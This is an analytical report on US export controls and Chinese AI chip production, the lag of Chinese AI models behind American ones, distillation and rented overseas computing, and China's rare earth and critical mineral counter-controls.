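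### High-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI estimates that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limited Huawei's output in 2026 more than a shortage of processors did. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million foreign stacks of this memory before US controls on it took effect at the turn of 2025. Epoch AI expects them to use up that stockpile in 2026. After that, they will depend on smuggling and two Chinese suppliers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

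CXMT has made fast progress in ordinary memory. China's share of the world memory market rose from almost nothing to 5 percent in five years, according to CSIS. Ma (2026) reported in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that in September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on its fifth-generation memory technology. SemiAnalysis found both CXMT and Samsung memory in the top version of the same Huawei phone.

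High-bandwidth memory is harder to make because manufacturers must grind memory dies very thin, stack them and connect them with thousands of vertical wires. One bad die or connection can ruin the stack. Chinese versions are about two generations behind the best. CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to this memory at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI uses a forecast of 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If CXMT meets that forecast and its yields improve, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei's Chinese supply of usable high-bandwidth memory would shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold in two years.

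Huawei has worked around the shortage by selling the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950DT uses high-bandwidth memory and moves 4 terabytes per second, while the 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes and probably uses something close to ordinary phone memory. The slower version suits the first stage of answering a prompt, when the model processes the whole prompt at once and the work is mostly arithmetic. It is much less suited to generating the answer, because the chip has to reread the model's parameters for each new piece of text.

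### The Shenzhen lithography machine

SMIC's transistor density will stay roughly half of TSMC's until at least 2030 if it has to keep using DUV light. A prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen might remove that constraint. Former ASML engineers reportedly built it with parts from older ASML machines, according to CSIS. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the machine could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

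After generating the light, the machine has to focus it with almost perfectly smooth mirrors, because glass lenses would absorb it, and then expose wafer after wafer without drifting out of alignment. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to chips made with EUV on the market. Chinese engineers may be quicker because they know that the design works and some of them helped to build it. But a prototype that contains ASML parts does not show that China can supply those parts itself. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese advanced lithography machines will be ready before 2030.

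The prototype is good evidence of China's effort but weaker evidence that the controls caused that effort. A technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, published in September 2015, set a target of making EUV machines in China before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen. The Dutch government did not block EUV exports until 2019. The same roadmap called for Chinese immersion DUV machines before 2025, but China still buys most of these from ASML.

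### Huawei's accelerators and their Chinese competitors

The Ascend 950 performs about 1 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI work. That is half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. In the more compact 4-bit format, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950.

The new Ascend 950 is also slower on paper than the Ascend 910C, as McGuire pointed out in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had ordered the dies through shell companies that hid the real buyer from TSMC. CSIS estimates that Huawei obtained 2 million dies, and McGuire estimates nearly 3 million, enough for 1 to 1.5 million chips with two dies each. Huawei's accelerator output in 2025 therefore largely reflected what it could get from abroad. The Ascend 950 depends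 much more on SMIC, so it is a better measure of domestic capacity.

In September 2026, Huawei brought the training version of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the chip would still trail Nvidia's best.

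Another strategy is to connect more chips. Nvidia links 72 of its chips in a rack so that any one can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's new system links 8,192, but distant chips have to share connections that can become congested. Good software can keep most of the traffic between neighboring chips, and some types of AI model divide easily into many small parts. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well this works.

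Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which reportedly match Nvidia's H20, according to CSIS. Nvidia's H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. At least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips. Biren, one of the smaller ones, increased its revenue roughly twentyfold in a year but took in only $184 million in the first half of 2026, according to *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026).

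### What the market shares count

In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34 percent of China's market for data-center accelerators and Huawei had 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in those six months, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Jensen Huang, who has long argued against the controls, says Nvidia had about 95 percent of the market before they were imposed (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026).

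The combined share of all Chinese suppliers is less certain, but it lies between 48 and 66 percent. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives IDC's total as 2.008 million accelerators, including 572,000 from Huawei. Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon together supplied about 965,000, or 48 percent of the market. The Chinese share would have been 66 percent if every chip that did not come from Nvidia had been Chinese, but some came from AMD. This range fits both the 50 percent that the research firm TrendForce had projected for 2026 and a July report by Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

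Huawei's Xu Zhijun claimed in September that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures for the first half of the year contradict him, though Huawei could have overtaken Nvidia since then.

These shares are based on the number of chips, so a weak accelerator counts as much as a strong one. Chips are also classified by brand, so an Ascend with a TSMC-made processor and Korean memory counts as Chinese.

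The figures for chipmaking tools are even easier to misread, because estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market differ. CSIS's localization study, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, puts the share at 10 to 15 percent before the controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. But Allen's equipment study puts it at 9.6 percent in 2023 and cites an estimate of 15 percent from the investment research firm Bernstein. Another estimate is 13.6 percent for 2024.

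Allen divides the dollar value of Chinese tools by total spending on chipmaking equipment by customers operating in China. His total includes very expensive foreign lithography machines and purchases by foreign-owned plants. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell do not define their share. Counting machines instead of dollars would give a higher figure, as would excluding lithography or foreign-owned plants. Chinese toolmakers' share by value is very unlikely to have risen from 9.6 to 25 percent in one year, because foreign toolmakers' sales in China were also growing quickly. The two sets of figures probably measure different things, and combining them would exaggerate the growth.

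| Market | Chinese share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| All chips, 2025 | About 30 percent, against a target of 70 | Chips produced in China as a share of Chinese consumption |
| Chipmaking tools, 2023 | 9.6 percent | Spending by all customers operating in China |
| Chipmaking tools, 2024 and 2025 | 25 and 35 percent | Share of the home market, with no further definition |
| AI accelerators, first half of 2026 | 48 to 66 percent | Number of chips sold under Chinese brands |

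Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell write that the 35 percent share of tools beat the Made in China 2025 target of 30 percent. But the roadmap that Allen quotes set that target for equipment at 20 to 14 nanometers, while much of the growth has probably come from tools for older chips. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, reportedly supplies 60 percent of one kind of furnace on SMIC's 28-nanometer lines, which is a real success but does not show that China met the target for 20 to 14 nanometers.

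### Multiplying output by performance

To compare total computing power, Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. It uses 16-bit arithmetic for the Ascend 910C, which does not support 8-bit. A company's annual output is the number of chips multiplied by the speed per chip.

| Estimate for 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
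|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

The chip counts and the two company totals are Epoch AI's median estimates, and the other figures follow from those estimates and the chips' published speeds. The estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips matches the number the company expected to ship, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip is six to seven times as fast, so its total computing power is about 26 times Huawei's. Huawei's total is therefore 3.8 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent in Epoch AI's most favorable estimate for Huawei.

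China's total output is still small compared with Nvidia's when its other chipmakers are included. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes 80 percent of China's AI computing power, which would put the national total at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 4.8 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei made only half, the total would be under 8 percent of Nvidia's output.

Removing foreign parts makes a bigger difference. About 43 percent of the computing power in Huawei's 2026 chips depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Without it, Huawei would make about 500,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the memory for the 950PR is Chinese. If only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory count, the total is about 120,000, roughly half a percent of Nvidia's.

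When a model generates an answer, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed, and Huawei's Ascend 950DT has half the memory speed of Nvidia's B300. If Huawei charges about $20,000 and Nvidia $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a buyer gets the same memory speed per dollar from both. But Nvidia's software is more mature, which lets developers use more of its chips' theoretical speed.

### Whether the shortfall is growing

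In December 2025, McGuire made the strongest case that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 accelerators in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, far more than most analysts expected. Even so, Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's would fall from 5 percent in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia would also make more chips and improve them faster. Under his less generous assumptions, the figure would be 1 percent by 2027.

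Part of McGuire's high estimate has held up better than the official American one. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000. If the 2026 estimate for Huawei is also too low by a factor of four, Huawei's output would still be about 15 percent of Nvidia's.

Domestic capacity is growing faster than the totals suggest. If only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory are counted, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to shrink from nearly 200-fold in 2026 to about 100-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's best chip will go from about 7 times as fast as Huawei's to 17.5 times as fast by 2027. China could therefore be catching up in memory while falling further behind in processors. Even after Huawei accelerated its plans in September 2026, Somala and Bye (2026) expected it to remain about four years behind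 Nvidia in both chip performance and total output until 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

Nvidia sells to the whole world, so the comparison with it does not measure how much computing power China has lost to the controls. A rough estimate can start from Nvidia's sales in China, which McGuire notes were 20 to 25 percent of its revenue before the controls. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about four times what all Chinese chipmakers produced, assuming Huawei accounts for 80 percent of their output. Smuggled chips, weakened Nvidia chips and chips rented abroad fill an unknown part of that gap. But without the controls, Huawei could also have kept using TSMC, so the loss might be larger.

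Using the same method, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, in an optimistic case for Chinese memory production. A fifth of Nvidia's expected output for 2028 would already be about 20 million. On these figures, domestic production would not make up for lost imports before 2030, even in this optimistic case.

Washington is responsible for only part of the shortfall. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes that year. If the number is right, Beijing was giving up a lot of computing power to protect its own suppliers.

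### Whether the controls created the demand

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell say the controls created a demand for Chinese products that decades of industrial policy had failed to create. They quote a 2025 CSIS study that found Chinese chipmakers were designing out American equipment. Many American toolmakers were still selling more in China each year because the market was growing, but they told CSIS that their sales would have grown much faster otherwise. These companies want looser controls, so they have an interest in stressing the damage.

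Some of the evidence in the localization study is weaker than the rest. The study links a 9.8 percent fall in China's chip output in 2022 to the controls, but Washington did not impose the countrywide controls until October of that year.

Allen doubts that the controls explain China's progress. China came to dominate both solar cells and the machines that make them, although Washington never restricted that equipment. Tesla helped China's electric car industry by opening a factory in Shanghai, which now gets more than 95 percent of its parts from local suppliers that also sell to Tesla's Chinese competitors. China could perhaps have risen in chip equipment the same way, by learning from foreign companies that wanted its business. Foreign toolmakers helped Chinese plants install and repair advanced equipment, and sometimes developed manufacturing processes for them, until the October 2022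 controls ended much of that help.

Allen also found that research spending by the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though a little more slowly after 2021. The rapid growth therefore does not appear to have begun with the controls. But Huawei's equipment subsidiaries publish no accounts, so the figures omit what may be the most determined Chinese effort. Chinese plants were also stockpiling foreign machines in those years, which would have delayed some orders for Chinese ones.

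China overtook foreign rivals in solar panels and electric cars without being under export controls. Those cases are less useful for predicting how its chip equipment industry would have done without controls, because chip equipment is far more complex, and Allen himself warns against drawing confident conclusions from them. From 2014 to 2018, Chinese toolmakers had subsidies and mostly free access to foreign technology but gained little market share, which supports Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell's view.

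However, the change began before the countrywide controls. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its production. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at that point, but it had seen what happened to ZTE and Huawei. This is close to what Copeland's theory predicts, since the company acted on what it expected rather than on what it had lost. Because this work began in 2019, comparing the years before and after 2022 would miss part of the effect of American pressure.

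Allen argues that no change in American policy could now persuade China to stop replacing foreign chipmaking tools. If the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, he says, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own. The analogy fits the Chinese government, which wants independence for security reasons, but it fits chipmakers less well because they mainly want machines that work.

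Chinese toolmakers have gained most where they already had usable products. They supply about 40 percent of the Chinese market for etching and thin-film deposition equipment, and they probably won many of those customers years earlier than they otherwise could have because of the threat of a cutoff.

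## Chinese AI models under limits on computing power

Chinese chipmakers produce less than a tenth as much AI computing power as Nvidia, yet most independent estimates in 2026 put the best Chinese AI models only four to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap has widened and narrowed since 2023 but has not closed permanently. Chinese developers keep up partly by getting more out of each chip, which reduces China's dependence on the United States, but China remains dependent because they also rent American chips abroad and train on the answers of American models.

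### The lag in months

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. By that score, American companies have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the US Commerce Department, treats AI models like students taking an exam. To evaluate V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI (2026) estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the pattern of successes and failures. The probability that a model solves a task is then

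p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))),

so a model has an even chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty. In April 2026 CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. On a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, CAISI's scores imply that OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included private ones, which developers could not easily train on. V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, but they scored 97 and 100 on a public set of high school math competition problems. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, so it is not neutral, but Epoch AI's average is close to CAISI's estimate.

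Some reports of parity may rest on tests that no longer distinguish between the best models. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). If most of the questions are easy for both models, their scores can be that close even when their abilities differ greatly.

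The lag shortened in the summer of 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the Chinese model, released in June, with an American model from the previous December. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six, because it did better on tests than in practical use.

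Tests by British and American government agencies supported the more cautious view, at least for hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. It also failed all 41 tasks that required writing an attack to run any code on the target. The best American models succeeded on 20.

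Moonshot came closest to the frontier in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 only the month before. By early December, however, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Its score had dropped to 46 or 47, probably because the tester had changed its scale, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. On another index, Kimi reached an American model's level 93 days after that model had set it.

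These figures vary partly because capabilities rise in jumps when companies release new models. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that an analyst can measure the lag from the nearest American model above the Chinese one, from the nearest one below it, or from a smoothed trend. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by four months and 8 points on Epoch AI's index. At the index's trend of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months.

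The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 points a year with older kinds of model, but has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. A seven-month lag meant a gap of about 3.5 points at the old pace and means a gap of about 8 now. Chinese developers have had to improve their models much faster than before to stay seven months behind.

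### Getting more from each chip

DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first countrywide controls. R1's release in January 2025 convinced many people that clever engineering could make up for worse chips. DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could do well with a weakened Nvidia chip, but it still depended on an American design manufactured by TSMC.

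The newest Chinese models save computing power by using only a small share of their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, for each piece of text. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 4 percent. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, says its November 2026 model, GLM-5.4, matches models three or four times its size.

American pressure may have encouraged this work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted after the 2022 controls toward compressing models and running them more efficiently. But ChatGPT appeared the month after those controls and would have drawn researchers to such problems anyway.

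American companies can also adopt any efficiency method that Chinese researchers publish, which limits how much these methods narrow the gap. If two rivals use a method that halves the computing power a model needs, the one with ten times as many chips still has a tenfold advantage. Chinese models are also not always cheaper to use than American ones. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, but Kimi K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's test of office work and took nearly an hour per task.

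### Giving models away

The best open-weight models are Chinese, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Open release helps a developer that is short of chips because many users run the model on their own hardware and outsiders improve it for free. Jin and colleagues found that, among models of similar size, the best versions modified by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the originals, though their advantage was smaller for large models.

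Jin and colleagues also looked for a response to American policy in "forks", the copies programmers make of a shared software project in order to change it. Around major US measures, forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, or one extra copy every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The difference was largest around export controls. This fits the idea that Chinese programmers turned to software nobody could take away from them, but better Chinese models came out in the same years and would have attracted programmers too.

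Beijing had encouraged open innovation since its Internet Plus strategy of 2015, well before the chip controls, and Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in 2026. Companies also had commercial reasons to release their models openly, since a newcomer can win users quickly by giving its product away. Open release is therefore weak evidence of balancing. It also departs from emulation, because a Chinese company that copied OpenAI or Anthropic would keep its best model closed.

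Chinese AI models have won users among China's rivals. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers now build products on Chinese models. But this gives Beijing little leverage, because a company that has downloaded a model such as Kimi can keep using it whatever Beijing decides.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used it in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve an Alibaba model. The American model had to work out each hard answer only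 once, and the Chinese team could then reuse it as often as it liked.

Distillation is common and legal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had told the Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitment.

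The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's improvement to its own architecture.

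American companies then made distillation harder, which provides a rough test of how much Chinese models depend on it. Chinese companies released no flagship model for about two months, until Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. *After Two Quiet Months for Chinese Models, Did Kimi K3.1 Pro Save Face?* (She Zongming, 2026) calls it the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. The model is good evidence against that extreme claim, but Moonshot could have collected answers from American models before the safeguards improved. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed a planned November release partly because of the new safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

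The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could also explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. American companies block many requests for attack code in the public versions of their models, so a distiller would find fewer good examples of hacking to copy than of ordinary programming. But a shortage of computing power or a lack of interest in hacking could produce the same weakness. On balance, the evidence fits the view that distillation is one important cause among several, and that some companies depend on it more than others.

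Distillation is only partly the emulation that realists predict. A Chinese company fits the prediction if it learns how Americans train models and then trains its own, because it can continue without them. A company that distills copies the results without necessarily learning how to produce them. Its model keeps the copied skills if the Americans cut off access, but the company needs answers from each new American model to stay close. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

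Distillation is also hard to call a Chinese state policy. Reuters found that government documents encourage it as a way to make AI cheaper for factories but do not tell companies to distill American models. Distillation saves the companies money, so they would have reason to do it even if Washington let them buy every chip they wanted.

### Chips at home and abroad

Using Chinese chips is the clearest case of internal balancing among the ways Chinese developers keep up. So far, these chips have probably helped more with running models than with training them. Beijing planned for the same split when it let in some H200s in July 2026, with the H200s meant for training and Chinese chips mainly for running models.

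Many companies rented Nvidia chips in other countries to train their models. Alibaba reportedly used some in a data center that another company operated for it in Johor, Malaysia. The US rule of November 2026 is meant to stop this. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could be delayed to the first quarter of 2027 or later for the same reason.

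Longer intervals between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were no further behind at release. Suppose a company's models are each four months behind at release and come out every six months. The lag grows from four months to ten before the next model cuts it back to four, so it averages seven. With a year between releases, it would grow to 16 months and average ten. The lag for China as a whole would grow less, because other companies would release models in between.

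Moonshot's forecast describes the worst case, since Washington may grant some licenses and companies may find ways around the rule. The company could also gain from a gloomy forecast if it persuaded Beijing to let in more H200s. But the forecast is more believable because a developer would not normally want customers and investors to hear that its next model may be late. Rental prices offer a little support. The hourly price of an Nvidia B300 fell 7 percent from the end of October, to $7.19, while Asian data centers looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The drop suggests Chinese demand was large enough to affect prices, although rental prices also fall for other reasons.

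If Moonshot is right, China's balancing is far from complete. If China had replaced American supply, its leading developers could lose access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia without taking twice as long to produce a model. The forecast also counts against the claim that the controls no longer hurt China, because the controls can slow a company down only if it needs what they restrict.

Moonshot had access to American chips abroad, and the controls before November 2026 left that access largely open. Kimi K3's success is therefore poor evidence that China can do without American chips or that strict controls would fail. If Washington had never restricted chips, Chinese models might already have caught up.

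Models released after the spring of 2027 will be a better test, because the rule's grace period for existing data centers runs until mid-February and some models now in training will have been trained mostly on foreign chips. If the new rule holds and Chinese developers still stay within eight months of the Americans, home-made chips and better methods will have replaced much of the computing power they now rent. A lag that grows well beyond a year would mean that the earlier models depended on rented chips more than their test scores indicated.

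## China's export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals

Since 2023 China has restricted exports of minerals that foreign makers of chips, cars and weapons need. These counter-controls are hard to place in realist theory, because withholding a mineral weakens a rival without increasing China's own capacity to make chips. They also allow a test of the backfire claim in the other direction, because here the United States and its allies lose supplies.

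### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are 17 metals, including neodymium, dysprosium and yttrium, that manufacturers use in small amounts for magnets, lasers and heat-resistant coatings. Most are fairly common in the Earth's crust. Permanent magnets account for about 95 percent of rare earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. These magnets go into electric cars, wind turbines, missiles and data centers. Small additions of dysprosium and terbium, two of the "heavy" rare earths, keep a magnet working when it gets hot.

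In 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the magnets made from them. Separating the metals is difficult because they occur in the same ore and behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A refinery has to repeat nearly the same step many times, and the process produces toxic and often radioactive waste. A country with a mine but no refinery therefore still depends on China. In 2020 California's Mountain Pass mine supplied about 15 percent of the world's rare earths but sent most of its ore concentrate to China for processing.

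China gained its dominance in rare earths long before the chip controls. Its government began promoting rare earth mining in 1975 and gave exporters tax rebates from 1985, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025). Low wages and lax environmental rules also helped. China's share of world output rose from 27 percent in 1990 to more than 90 percent by 2008, while plants in France, Japan and the United States closed.

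Gallium and germanium go into radar chips, fiber optics and night-vision equipment. Producers recover them mainly as by-products of refining aluminum, zinc and other materials. A high gallium price does little to increase supply, because an aluminum producer earns most of its money from aluminum.

### How China's licensing works

A Chinese exporter of a controlled mineral has to apply to the commerce ministry for a license and say who will use the material and for what. When the ministry required licenses for seven rare earths in April 2025, exporters immediately stopped shipping while they waited for approvals, according to ORF America's *How China's Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification*. A license requirement can work as a temporary ban, and afterward the ministry can decide which countries and companies get supplies first.

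*Divide and Rule?* (Evenett 2026) cites European Union officials who reported that China approved about half of export license applications in October 2025 and 75 percent by December. By then China's commerce ministry had also started to issue general licenses, which last a year, set a volume for each customer, and mostly help large, established buyers.

In October 2025 Beijing announced a much broader rule, modeled on the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese approval to export a magnet if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value, or if its maker had used Chinese refining or magnet technology. A German factory that put five cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium into a $50 magnet would have had to ask Beijing before selling it abroad. The ministry planned to refuse most military buyers and to review semiconductor applications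 case by case.

The rule was due to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Beijing suspended it before then, so China's ability to enforce it is untested. Customs officers can't tell where the dysprosium in a magnet came from by looking at it, so Beijing would have relied mainly on cutting off supplies to companies it found or suspected to be breaking the rule.

### What each measure answered

| Chinese measure | What came just before | Status in early December 2026 |
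|---|---|---|
| July 2023: licenses for gallium and germanium | Japanese and Dutch limits on chipmaking tools | In force |
| December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and on selling any dual-use goods to its military | US controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, one day earlier | Mineral ban suspended to January 27, 2027; military ban in force |
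| April 2025: licenses for seven rare earths and magnets that contain them | President Trump's worldwide tariffs, two days earlier | In force |
| October 2025: licenses for five more rare earths, some battery materials and processing technology, and the rule on foreign-made products | US rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries, ten days earlier | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |

China took three of these steps in response to chip controls, but the most damaging step, in April 2025, was a response to tariffs. *China's Tight Control Over Rare Earths Remains Painful Legacy of Invalidated Tariffs* noted in May 2026 that this step had outlasted most of those tariffs. Beijing responded so quickly each time that it must have prepared the measures in advance and waited for an occasion to use them.

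Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce on October 30, 2025, in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October controls and, soon afterward, the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. On November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension of the October controls ran out, the commerce ministry extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On November 24, the ministry also extended the suspension of the ban by two months, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

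The truce left much of the system in place. Exporters still need case-by-case licenses for the seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also still bans sales of dual-use items to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Washington seems to have accepted this. In October 2025 it said that China had promised to "effectively eliminate" its mineral controls, but it dropped that wording after another summit in May 2026, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026).

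Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, without announcing anything on rare earths. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that a longer extension would probably have to wait for the December G20 summit in Miami. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said that Beijing had learned to fulfill its promises step by step, which lets it hold something back in case Washington takes a harder line.

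### Shortages and prices

Chinese exports of the controlled rare earths and magnets fell sharply in April and May 2025. Some carmakers held only about a week's supply of magnets. Suzuki stopped making one model in Japan, carmakers in India cut production, and some American and European plants slowed or closed temporarily. Shipments recovered within months, and the European Central Bank economists Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues judged that the measures were too brief to affect whole economies.

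The gap between Chinese and foreign prices has lasted longer. In its 2026 outlook, the IEA found that gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. Gallium outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its price at the start of 2025, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. Beijing had suspended its ban on sales to the United States five months earlier, but the licensing rules of 2023 still applied, and little Chinese gallium was reaching American buyers. Chinese companies kept paying the old price, which gives chipmakers and magnet makers in China an advantage over foreign competitors.

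American buyers of yttrium, which protects jet engines from heat, fared worst. China sent the United States 333 tons in the eight months before the April 2025 controls and 17 tons in the eight months after, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. Aerospace manufacturers rationed their supplies. Shipments rose in July 2026 (Smith, *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector*, 2026), but in November total American rare earth imports were still nearly 75 percent below their level before the restrictions (Newsroom America, *CSIS*, 2026).

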